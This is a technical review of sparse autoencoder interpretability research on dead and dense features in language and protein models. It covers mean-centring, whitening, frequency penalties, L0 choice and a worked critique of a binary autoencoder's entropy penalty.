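At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead at the end. Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the average activation, which $\gamma$ does not measure. AlphaFold3 and one layer of the protein model ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of features dead, but AlphaFold3's average activation vector is 160 times as long. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead for AlphaFold3 and 83% for ESM3.

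AuxK does little for features with permanently negative scores. Its extra loss applies ReLU to the dead features first, so a feature that is always below zero contributes nothing and receives no gradient. AuxK doesn't make the bias learn faster either. In these experiments, it helped by preventing new deaths, which occur when some live features overshoot and end up below zero while the activations of the dominant features are shrinking. At $\gamma = 20$, new deaths cancelled half of the revivals in normal training, and AuxK prevented nearly all of these deaths. At $\gamma = 30$, new deaths cancelled almost all of the revivals with or without AuxK.

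Ghost gradients reach features with negative scores, but when a score is very negative, the exponential they use is close to zero, and so is its gradient. Simon and colleagues suspect that this is why, in their tests, ghost gradients did not fix the deaths caused by the offset, but they have not confirmed it.

### Subtracting the average

The simplest remedy, mean-centring, is to set the input bias to the average activation before training starts. The shift is then zero for every feature. This reduced the share of features dead at the start from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. After training, it made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, which had few dead features to begin with.

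The choice of average matters for some language models. In ModernBERT, a few tokens have extremely large activations, which pull the arithmetic mean far from the typical token's activation. Centring on the arithmetic mean raised the share of features dead at the start of training from 55% to 89% in one ModernBERT layer, and from 35% to 88% in a layer of ModernBERT-Large. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because a few extreme tokens barely move it. This reduced the share to zero in both layers. For 15 of the 19 models in the suite, the two averages were nearly the same.

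Centring also improved the features when the data had a large offset. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, the average similarity between a true direction and the closest learned feature was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192 features. Simon and colleagues tested feature quality on synthetic, protein and vision data but not on language models, where centring would have less to correct.

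### When the variation has too few directions

Centring did not solve the problem on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where 73% of features were still dead before training. Its activations vary mostly along a few directions, with four of the 4,096 principal components holding 99% of the variance. Features that point along one of those four get large scores on many inputs, so features that point elsewhere, whose scores are small, never reach the top $k$.

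PCA whitening removes this imbalance by rescaling the activations so that every principal component has the same variance. It reduced the share of initially dead features to zero on every model in the suite. For the language models, centring alone was enough on the layers compared.

There is some evidence that whitening changes language-model features in other ways. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised the accuracy of single features at identifying known properties of text from 0.754 to 0.809, but lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794. None of their five measures counts dead or dense features. Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute the reconstruction loss, so the improvement can't be fully explained by a loss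 that gives every direction equal weight, which is the explanation Simon and colleagues give.

A milder form of the same imbalance is common inside language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, studied attention outputs, the vectors that a layer's attention heads add to the residual stream. They measured how evenly the activations spread over the available directions with the effective rank,

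$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l},$$

where $s_j$ measures the spread of the centred activations along principal component $j$ (its singular value). If the spread is equal in every direction, the effective rank equals the number of dimensions. It is around 60% of that number for attention outputs and around 90% for the residual stream. Simon and colleagues use the squares of these values, which gives lower figures, so the effective ranks in the two studies are not comparable.

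Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on both kinds of activation in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The table shows the share of dead features in a dictionary of 32,768.

| Layer and activation | Effective rank | Dead, L0 = 32 | Dead, L0 = 64 | Dead, L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
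| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

SAEs trained on attention outputs have many more dead features at every layer and sparsity level. But effective rank can't be the only cause. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 46% of the features were dead in one SAE and almost none in the other. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between effective rank and dead features but don't identify the causal mechanism. They also started training with all biases at zero, so a mean offset may account for part of the difference.

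Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes the starting directions of the features, not the data. It finds the principal components of the activations, keeps the top 768, and projects every random decoder vector onto the space they span. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. In separate runs on layer 15 attention outputs at an L0 of 50, an ordinary TopK SAE had about 16,100 dead features out of 32,768, one with AuxK had 55, and one with the new initialisation had 4. The new initialisation also gave the lowest reconstruction error. The success of AuxK suggests that most of these dead features had positive scores on some tokens but scored too low to be in the top $k$, since AuxK gives no gradient to features that are always negative.

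In larger dictionaries, with up to a million features, the new initialisation left more features dead than AuxK did but still reconstructed the activations better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction.

Switching the optimiser from Adam, the usual choice, to SparseAdam reduced the number of dead features further. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients for every weight. If a feature is inactive for a long time, this average goes out of date, and the next time the feature fires, the update can be large enough to silence it again. SparseAdam updates the average only when the feature is active. Combined with the new initialisation, it cut the share of dead features in a million-feature SAE from 87% to under 1%. On the residual stream, the initialisation made little difference.

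### Dense features that remain after training

The mean offset explains why features can be always on before training. Simon and colleagues tracked dead features during training but not firing rates, so their results don't show whether these features stay dense. An offset could well leave some dense features after training, because until the input bias has learned the average, some features have to supply a nearly constant vector on every token. One could test this by training the same SAE with and without centring, comparing how many features fire on more than 10% of tokens, and checking whether the decoder directions of the extra dense features sum to roughly $\mu$.

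It is unlikely to be the main explanation for language models, though. According to Simon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues already centred their activations, and GPT-2 has a low $\gamma$. Their SAEs on GPT-2 small still had features that fired on 20% to 40% of tokens. Centring removes only what is constant across tokens. If the model uses a direction whose value is well above its average on a third of tokens, a feature for that direction will be dense even in a centred SAE.

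## Intervention experiments on dense features

A dense feature could be a by-product of SAE training, or it could record something that the language model itself keeps active on most tokens. Reading the texts on which it fires rarely shows which is true. To find out, Sun and colleagues deleted the directions that dense features use and trained new SAEs without them. They also altered some of those directions inside the model to see how its output changed.

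### Removing the dense directions and training again

The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. It had four steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on 1 billion tokens of web text and find the features that fire on more than 10% of tokens.
2. Delete the space that those features span from every activation. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, the new activation is $x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$.
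3. Train a new SAE on the altered activations.
4. As a control, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of features that are not dense.

The new SAE had far fewer dense features than either the original SAE or the control, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 features. If dense features came from the training procedure alone, it should have developed a new set in the remaining directions. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the earlier workshop abstract, reports that no new dense features appeared, and that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but divide it into different features.

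Longer training doesn't seem to remove dense features either. In each of these runs, their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

These results are good evidence that the cause of dense features lies in the activations, but weaker evidence that each dense feature represents a single signal. If one direction carried a hundred unrelated concepts, each present on 0.4% of tokens, a feature along that direction would fire on $1 - 0.996^{100}$, or about 33%, of tokens. Deleting the direction would remove all hundred concepts and the dense feature, just as it would if the model had stored one dense signal there.

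The control matches the number of features deleted but not how much of the variation in the activations they account for. A feature that fires on 40% of tokens usually accounts for much more variation than one that fires on 0.1%, so deleting the dense subspace probably removed more variation than the control did. A stricter control would delete directions that account for the same amount of variation but belong to sparse features.

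### Two features for one line

Many dense features come in antipodal pairs, which are two features with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each feature an antipodality score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $w$ is a feature's encoder direction and $d$ its decoder direction. For a perfect pair, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical features would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores near 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

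Such pairs arise because a feature's activation can't be negative. Suppose the model stores a positive or negative number $c$ along a direction $u$. Feature A, which points along $u$, can represent only the positive values, so the SAE needs a feature B along $-u$ for the negative ones. When $c = 2$, A has activation 2, B is off, and the output is $2u$. When $c = -1.5$, A is off, B has activation 1.5, and the output is $-1.5u$. If $c$ is positive about as often as negative and seldom close to zero, each feature fires on nearly half of all tokens.

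Most dense features scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma, and in a JumpReLU SAE on an earlier Gemma layer, so it doesn't depend on one design or model.

A count of dense features can overstate the number of directions they describe, since a hundred dense features in perfect pairs would describe only fifty. The pairing also suggests why these features are dense. SAEs suit concepts that are absent from most tokens, but a quantity such as position within a sentence has a value on every token.

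A group of dense features also points along or against the SAE's decoder bias, which usually learns something close to the average activation. This alignment could be left over from the start of training, when the mean offset can keep features always on. Or the model may vary how far its activations extend along the average direction. The alignment alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Six kinds of dense feature

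Sun and colleagues studied what dense features represent using Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For most of the analysis, they used one residual-stream SAE of about 16,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted dense features into six classes using automatic tests. The tests' cutoffs are judgement calls, and a few features passed more than one test.

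| Class | What the features track | Test for membership | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction | text position in all layers; paragraph and sentence mostly before layer 10 |
| Context-binding | the current topic of a particular text | more than 75% of changes under steering go the intended way | middle layers |
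| Nullspace | a part of the residual stream with little direct effect on the next token | more than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in that part | late layers |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or most suppresses share a first character | dense only at the final layer |
| Meaningful-word | whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 | early layers |
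| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 | one pair per layer, fairly consistently |

The position test used 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and measured the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the input. Extra line breaks added only for formatting did not affect the paragraph features, which suggests that these features follow real paragraphs. But full stops and line breaks tend to occur together, so sentence and paragraph features are hard to tell apart. The correlations use the activation's full projection onto the feature's direction, including values too small to make the feature fire, so they are evidence more about the direction than about when the feature fires.

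**Meaningful-word features.** Sun and colleagues used 10,000 sentences labelled with parts of speech to test how well each label predicts whether a feature fires. For a yes-or-no label, the AUC is the average of the share of firing tokens that have the label and the share of silent tokens that lack it. Chance gives 0.5. Single labels such as "verb" predicted poorly, so they combined the content words into one group, which reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers. Because they chose this group after narrower ones had failed, it may only approximate what these features track.

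At layer 25, 114 alphabet features promote or suppress tokens that share a first letter, and 21 of them are dense. One feature for the letter R fires on 16% of tokens, and of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R. Far fewer than 16% of English words begin with R, so most of its firings must come before tokens that begin with another letter. Narrower features, such as one for tokens that begin with "br", fire on only about 0.6% of tokens. The broad and narrow features have much the same function, but only the broad ones exceed the 10% threshold for density.

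Only one antipodal pair of the SAE's dense features reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. Other dense features had little overlap with this component, or with the top five components together. Changing the L0 or the dictionary size neither removed the aligned features nor added many more. These features can be described geometrically, but they generally can't be understood from the text on which they fire.

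### Changing what the model writes

Some features in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text, and the topic of those stretches varies between texts. One pair at layer 12 seems to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may mark which of a text's topics is currently active, rather than represent a fixed topic.

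To test this, they had Gemma 2 2B continue passages of at least 400 tokens. For each pair of features, they generated one ordinary continuation and two steered ones, one towards each feature. Steering removed the pair's component from the activation at the last token, then added the chosen feature's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation was closer to the earlier stretches where one feature fired or to those where the other did, or answered that it was unclear.

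When steering changed a verdict, the change went in the intended direction 76.5% of the time for one pair at layer 12 and 81.5% of the time for one pair at layer 13. If steering only added randomness, this should happen about half the time.

The judge also repeated the task using stretches from other texts. For the 11 best-scoring pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Part of this rise is expected, since any continuation resembles the passage it continues more than it resembles an unrelated one. The direction of the changed verdicts is stronger evidence, because both sets of examples come from the same passage. Sun and colleagues don't rule out that these features represent a general property too abstract to describe.

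### Changing how certain the model is

The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions of the residual stream barely affect these scores, and these form the matrix's approximate nullspace. Earlier research had found that a large part of the residual stream's norm lies in this space, so Sun and colleagues suspected that some dense features exist to reconstruct the component there.

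They measured how much of each feature's encoder direction lies in the ten least influential directions. At layer 25, 99.6% of features fell below their cutoff of 0.2. Of the few above it, 75% were dense, and those dense features made up 40% of all dense features in that SAE.

These directions can still affect predictions through RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the unembedding. A large component in the nullspace makes the vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks the other components. The token scores then move closer together, which makes the prediction less certain (higher entropy).

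Sun and colleagues fixed the activation along each nullspace direction at a constant value and measured the change in the model's entropy, with 50 random features for comparison. Some nullspace features had much larger effects than the random ones. Removing the information in the most influential pair of features lowered the entropy, as the mechanism predicts. The effect was much smaller when they held the RMSNorm scaling fixed, so most of it must come from the rescaling. The pair's activation also correlates strongly with the model's entropy on ordinary text.

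This is the best evidence that the model uses a dense direction, because it combines an intervention with a specific mechanism. But it applies to only some nullspace features. Others had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues can only speculate about what they do.

### How dense features change through the model

The share of dense features is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. It also peaks briefly in the first five layers, mostly because of part-of-speech features, but these peaks disappear if the cutoff is 20% or 30%. Sun and colleagues attribute the peaks to variation between training runs.

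They also compared the dense subspaces of different layers by the angles between them. An angle near 0° means two subspaces largely coincide, and one near 90° means they have little in common. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Random sets of 100 non-dense features gave angles near 90° for every pair of layers.

Each layer has its own SAE, so chance events in a single training run cannot easily explain the agreement. Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer adds to the residual stream it receives, so they are not fully independent evidence. But the random sets come from the same layers and show no such agreement.

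### What remains unexplained

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found. The nullspace and alphabet classes could cover up to 60% of the dense features at layer 25, so coverage must be lower at other layers. Most of the interpretation comes from JumpReLU SAEs for one model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity level per layer.

They suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones, but they have no way yet to tell these apart from real dense signals. Even where the signals are real, the features may not match them one to one. If the model represents sentence position and paragraph position along two directions, an SAE can reconstruct both equally well with two blends of those directions. The sparsity penalty hardly favours the unblended features, because blended and unblended features alike would fire on many tokens. This would explain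 why the dense subspace is the same across random seeds while the individual features differ.

Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and found plausible meanings for six, including commas, line breaks, content words and places where a sentence could end. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately), and each of its features can contribute to several layers.

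The dictionary size makes this more surprising, because larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones, and Chen and Batson had expected 30 million features to be enough to break up the dense ones. But they relied on their own reading of ten features and did not test whether the model uses them.

Chen and Batson did not find antipodal pairs. The two features with the most opposite meanings, one active where a sentence is unlikely to end and the other where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. They point out that a transcoder describes what a layer does to its input, so two features with opposite triggers need not have opposite effects. Antipodal pairs may therefore be specific to networks that reconstruct a single set of activations.

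### Penalising frequent features

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, part of Google DeepMind's March 2025 progress update, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith tried to train dense features away. The usual L0 penalty depends only on the mean firing rate, so they added a term that grows with the square of each feature's rate. With $\hat p_i$ for the firing rate in a batch, the penalty has the form

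$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( \hat p_i + \frac{\hat p_i^{\,2}}{\omega} \right).$$

The constant $\omega$ sets the firing rate above which the squared term dominates. For example, with $\omega = 0.1$, a feature that fires on 40% of tokens has a penalty of $0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0$, while 200 features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens have a combined penalty of about 0.41. The ordinary penalty would be 0.4 in both cases.

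They kept the linear term because a purely squared penalty would remove the rarest features along with the most frequent. For a given mean firing rate, that penalty is smallest when every feature fires equally often.

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It removed most high-frequency features and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty at the same L0, though still competitive with TopK and Gated SAEs.

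The effect on interpretability depends on how the scores are averaged. The plain mean over features showed no clear pattern, though the JumpReLU designs did slightly worse than the others. When Smith and colleagues weighted each score by firing rate, the new penalty generally did better than the ordinary one, and Gated SAEs did best at low L0. At high L0, interpretability rose as more features became active, the opposite of the trend in other designs. They had no good explanation for this.

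Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the new SAEs were better. Frequent features may represent real directions that nobody has yet learned to interpret. The penalty may also split each frequent feature into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to understand. In the example above, replacing the 40% feature with four that each fire on 10% of tokens would reduce the penalty from 2.0 to 0.8. The average number of active features per token and the ordinary penalty would not change.

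The weighted mean score generally rose, so the replacement features were probably easier to explain on average. If a feature with a score of 0.1 had split into four features that also scored 0.1, with the same total number of firings, the weighted mean would have stayed the same.

But features that are easier to explain don't necessarily describe the model more accurately. A commenter on the proposal argued that frequent features might together describe a dense subspace, in which case splitting them could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from what the model does. One of the researchers agreed that this was plausible, but defended improvised training methods as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter replied that automatic interpretability scores don't reliably measure that.

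Google DeepMind has since used a frequency penalty in a large public release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main penalty keeps the number of active features near a target, and a second penalty acts specifically on high-frequency features. A lack of dense features in these SAEs therefore partly reflects the training objective, which limits what they can show about dense signals in Gemma 3.

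The study by Sun and colleagues presents its results as a challenge to penalties of this kind, but it shares an author, Rajamanoharan, with *Gemma Scope 2* and the paper that introduced the original penalty.

Other researchers try to preserve frequent features. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, an announcement of open SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, recommends Matryoshka training for finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech. In this method, the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations reasonably well without the rest, which encourages it to learn broad concepts. In an ordinary SAE, a feature for nouns may stop firing wherever a feature for a particular noun fires, which is called feature absorption. The noun feature then fires less often than nouns occur. McDougall and colleagues combine Matryoshka training with the frequency penalty, so the two may have opposite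 effects on features for very common concepts.

### Getting the number of active features wrong

Some unclear dense features may result from a poor choice of L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value for each set of activations, and that an SAE with too few active features mixes concepts that tend to occur together.

They first showed this on synthetic data with five known concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One of them, concept A, tended to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Training moved another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, away from the correct solution it started with. The features for the other four concepts each picked up part of concept A. When the correlations were negative, these features picked up a negative part of it instead.

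SAEs mix concepts in one feature because this lowers reconstruction error when too few features can be active. If a feature for one concept also includes part of a second that often occurs with it, the SAE can represent some of both with one active feature. In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE restricted to 5 active features reached a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction, so training on reconstruction error favours the incorrect dictionary.

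Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not count dense features in their language-model SAEs, so their study gives no direct evidence on whether a better L0 would remove them. Two results from the larger synthetic test are still relevant:

- A low L0 did the most damage to the features that should track frequent concepts. Some of the dense features that nobody can interpret could therefore be real signals blended with others.
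- The concepts' firing rates fell evenly from 34.5% to 5%, so 41 of the 50 were present more than 10% of the time. The SAE with the correct L0 recovered all of them. By the usual cutoff it was full of dense features, and an SAE without any would have been wrong.

Common SAEs may well have too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200 to 250, whereas most open SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. They base this on the idea that a feature for a single concept should barely overlap with an activation that lacks the concept, so widespread overlap suggests that features mix concepts. In the models they tested, the L0 just above the point where overlap rises sharply was also the best for identifying known properties of text from small groups of features. They consider the measure imperfect because it is less consistent when L0 is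 too high.

This also makes the frequency penalty harder to evaluate. Smith and colleagues compared reconstruction at equal L0, but if that L0 is too low, the SAE with the smaller error may be the one that mixes more concepts. Reconstruction error is therefore not enough to judge whether the penalty made the features better or worse. One could train SAEs at several L0 values, for instance from 50 to 300, and check whether the dense features become easier to interpret.

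### When having no dense features is an improvement

Deleting the dense subspace and adding a frequency penalty both remove most dense features, and the two results are compatible. Deletion shows that some signal in the activations leads an ordinary SAE to learn dense features, and the penalty shows that an SAE can reconstruct the activations almost as well without those features. Neither experiment shows what the signal is, or what happens to it when the penalty removes the features.

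For example, an ordinary SAE might represent a token's position in its sentence with one antipodal pair of features, active on most tokens. A penalised SAE could instead use a dozen features, each active for a narrow range of positions in a certain kind of sentence, and none on more than 10% of tokens. A researcher would then have to find and combine the dozen features to recover the position. The penalised SAE could also leave the position out and accept a slightly larger reconstruction error, in which case a researcher could not learn about it from the features.

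If the dense feature had been a mixture of a hundred rare concepts, replacing it with a separate feature for each concept would be a real improvement. The firing rates would be much the same in all three cases.

A direct test would be to train an ordinary SAE and one with a frequency penalty on the same activations, then measure how much of the ordinary SAE's dense subspace the penalised SAE reconstructs. If it reconstructs little, the signal has gone into the reconstruction error. If it reconstructs most of the subspace, researchers could then check how many features represent it and whether each has a clear meaning. They could also repeat the entropy experiment using only the penalised SAE's reconstruction, to check whether it preserves a signal that the model is known to use. Sun and colleagues did not train SAEs with a frequency penalty, and Smith and colleagues did not examine what happened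 to the dense subspace.

Binary codes need the same test. Having no dense features is a clear gain for a binary coder only where the dense signals were not real, but at least the entropy signal in Gemma 2 2B appears to be real.

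## The argument for binary codes, tested on paper

A binary code records only whether each feature is on or off. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, argue that an autoencoder with such a code, trained with an entropy penalty, avoids both dense and dead features. Their argument has five steps:

1. The penalties in ordinary SAEs act on one token at a time, so they do not limit how often a particular feature fires across the data.
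2. Sparsity across tokens needs a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens.
3. Entropy can serve as that penalty. It measures how hard a unit's value is to predict, so a code with low total entropy should consist of units that fire rarely and do not duplicate one another.
4. The entropy of real-valued activations is extremely expensive to compute, because it requires an integral over a space of thousands of dimensions. If every unit is 0 or 1, the average value of each unit is enough for an estimate.
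5. Features in an ordinary SAE differ in scale. When researchers rank features by activation and keep the top few, those with large activations always make the list and those with small ones never do. Binary units all have the same scale.

The first step is correct, since the L0 penalty depends only on the mean firing rate. The second is also reasonable, but a batch penalty doesn't require binary activations. Smith and colleagues added a frequency penalty to JumpReLU SAEs that uses only each feature's firing rate, and those SAEs keep their real-valued activations. One could compute the entropy of their on/off pattern in the same way. Step 4 therefore explains why binary units make the entropy of the whole code easy to estimate, but it doesn't show that removing dense features requires binary units.

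In step 5, "dense" and "dead" have a different meaning. Suppose one feature has activations of 20 to 30 on most tokens, and another fires on only a few tokens, with activations of 0.5 to 2. The second feature is alive by the usual definition, but its activation may never be among the ten largest on any token. A binary code moves this difference in scale from the activations to the decoder, where one unit's vector can be ten times as long as another's.

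### How the autoencoder works

For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$h = \text{step}(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b,$$

where the step function gives 1 for a score of zero or more and 0 for a negative score. The decoder adds up the vectors of the units that are on, each at full strength, and then adds the bias $b$. By default there are four times as many units as dimensions, which gives 8,192 units for Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with 2,048 dimensions.

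Training uses batches of $B = 512$ activation vectors. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of the batch on which unit $i$ is on, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2 \;-\; \alpha_e \sum_{i} \hat{p}_i \log_2 \hat{p}_i \;+\; \alpha_c \sum_{i \neq j} \lvert \text{cov}(h_i, h_j) \rvert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the entropy penalty. The third penalizes correlations between pairs of units, whether positive or negative. It is meant to make the entropy estimate accurate, because the entropies of the separate units add up to the entropy of the whole code only if the units are independent.

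The covariance penalty can't guarantee full independence. Suppose two independent units are each on half the time, and a third is on when exactly one of them is on. No pair is correlated, yet the first two units completely determine the third. The three units' separate entropies add up to 3 bits, but the code carries only 2.

Both weights, $\alpha_e$ and $\alpha_c$, are $10^{-7}$ by default. To extract features, Cho and colleagues trained for 200 passes over about 6.6 million activation vectors. They kept the entropy weight at zero for the first 50 passes, which gave the units time to learn a reconstruction before the entropy penalty applied.

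As in JumpReLU SAEs, the step function needs a surrogate gradient in training, here the derivative of the sigmoid:

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_i} := s(z_i)\,\big(1 - s(z_i)\big), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $z_i$ is the unit's score before the step. A Japanese conference version of the work, *二値化スパースオートエンコーダ* by 趙, 楊 and colleagues (2026), prints this formula with the step function in place of $s$. That must be a misprint, because the product would then be zero for every score and the encoder could not learn.

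### What the entropy penalty favours

The entropy of a unit that is on with probability $p$ is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

In both versions of the paper, the printed penalty contains only the first half of the entropy formula. That half would be the full entropy if the units were mutually exclusive outcomes whose probabilities added up to 1. But the units' firing rates add up to L0, and each unit can be on or off regardless of the others.

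Several consequences for the loss follow from the formulas by arithmetic, but Cho and colleagues have not published them. The table compares the penalty on a single unit under the two forms. Its last two columns divide the penalty by the firing rate to give the penalty per firing, and include the frequency penalty of Smith and colleagues with $\omega = 0.1$ for comparison.

| Firing rate | Printed entropy | Full entropy | Printed entropy per firing | Frequency penalty per firing |
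|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.011 | 9.97 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 0.066 | 0.081 | 6.64 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.332 | 0.469 | 3.32 | 2 |
| 37% | 0.531 | 0.951 | 1.43 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.137 | 0.469 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.01 | 10.9 |

The printed penalty peaks at a firing rate of $1/e$, or about 37%, and falls to zero at both ends. Below the peak it pushes a unit towards never firing, and above the peak towards always firing. A unit that is on 99% of the time receives a penalty of 0.014, about a fifth of the penalty for one that is on 1% of the time. Full entropy peaks at 50% and penalizes those two units equally. Both forms penalize unpredictable firing, so neither penalizes a unit that is always on.

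The penalty per firing matters more for dense features. Unlike the frequency penalty, an entropy penalty gets smaller per firing as a unit fires more often. This suits compression, which gives common events short codes, but a penalty on dense features should do the opposite.

Take the earlier example of a dictionary with 16,384 features, 32 of them active on each token. If all the features fire equally often, the printed entropy is 288. In the uneven version, with twenty dense features and thousands of dead ones, it is about 212. The full entropy is about 334 for the even version and 256 for the uneven one. For the same L0, minimising either form of the entropy therefore favours the dictionary with dense and dead features.

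Each unit can also be replaced by its mirror image without changing any reconstruction. Reversing the signs of the unit's encoder and decoder vectors, and adding its old decoder vector to the bias $b$, makes it fire exactly when it used to be off. Its covariances with other units only change sign, so the covariance penalty stays the same. Only the entropy term, as printed, changes, and it is lower for the mirror image of any unit that fires, but less than half the time. The solution with the lowest printed loss therefore has no units with firing rates between 0 and 50%.

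Training may not reach that solution. A unit moving in small steps from a firing rate of 1% to 99% would have to pass through rates near 50%, where the penalty is high. However, random starting weights are about as likely to push a unit towards being mostly on as mostly off, and the loss does not favour units that fire rarely. One might therefore expect many mostly-on units after training.

The need to reconstruct the input also limits the effect of the entropy penalty. A unit that is always on only duplicates the bias, so making a useful unit constant increases the reconstruction error. Going from being on 50% of the time to 100% lowers a unit's entropy penalty by only $5 \times 10^{-8}$. If the 8,192 units together reduced the reconstruction error by only 0.01, the average unit would account for $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, about 24 times as much. The entropy penalty should therefore matter mainly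 for units that contribute very little to reconstruction.

It's unclear whether the experiments used the printed entropy formula. Cho and colleagues tested their entropy estimate on synthetic vectors, each the sum of a random selection from $r$ perpendicular directions. Each direction was present half the time, so the data contain $r$ bits of information. They report that their estimates closely matched $r$ for values up to 512. If one unit represents each direction, the printed formula gives only $r/2$, while full entropy gives $r$. The experiments may therefore have used full entropy, or the autoencoder may have used more units than necessary. The training code would show which. Full entropy would remove the preference for mostly-on mirror images, but not the preference for concentrating firings in a few units.

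### A quantity with eight levels

Many of the dense features that Sun and colleagues explained track something that has a value on every token, such as position. A single binary unit can't represent such a value. Cho and colleagues expect their autoencoder to split continuous attributes into several units, and they consider this reasonable for that reason.

Suppose a quantity has eight equally likely levels, from 0 to 7. A binary code could represent it in at least three ways. It could use three units as binary digits worth 4, 2 and 1, so that level 5 turns on the first and last. It could use one unit for each level. Or it could use seven threshold units, with the first on at level 1 and above, the second on at level 2 and above, and so on.

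| Code | Firing rates | Average number on | Printed entropy | Full entropy | Covariance penalty (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 binary digits | 50% each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 units, one per level | 12.5% each | 1 | 3 | 4.35 | 0.88 |
| 7 threshold units | 12.5% to 87.5% | 3.5 | 2.81 | 5.62 | 3.94 |

Both forms of entropy and the covariance penalty favour the three binary digits, each of which is on for half of all tokens. An ordinary L0 penalty would favour one unit per level, because that code has the fewest units on at once. With sixteen levels, each single-level unit would fire on 6.25% of tokens, which is below the usual cutoff for dense features. The printed entropy would be 4 for these units and 2 for four binary digits, so this entropy would still favour the digits.

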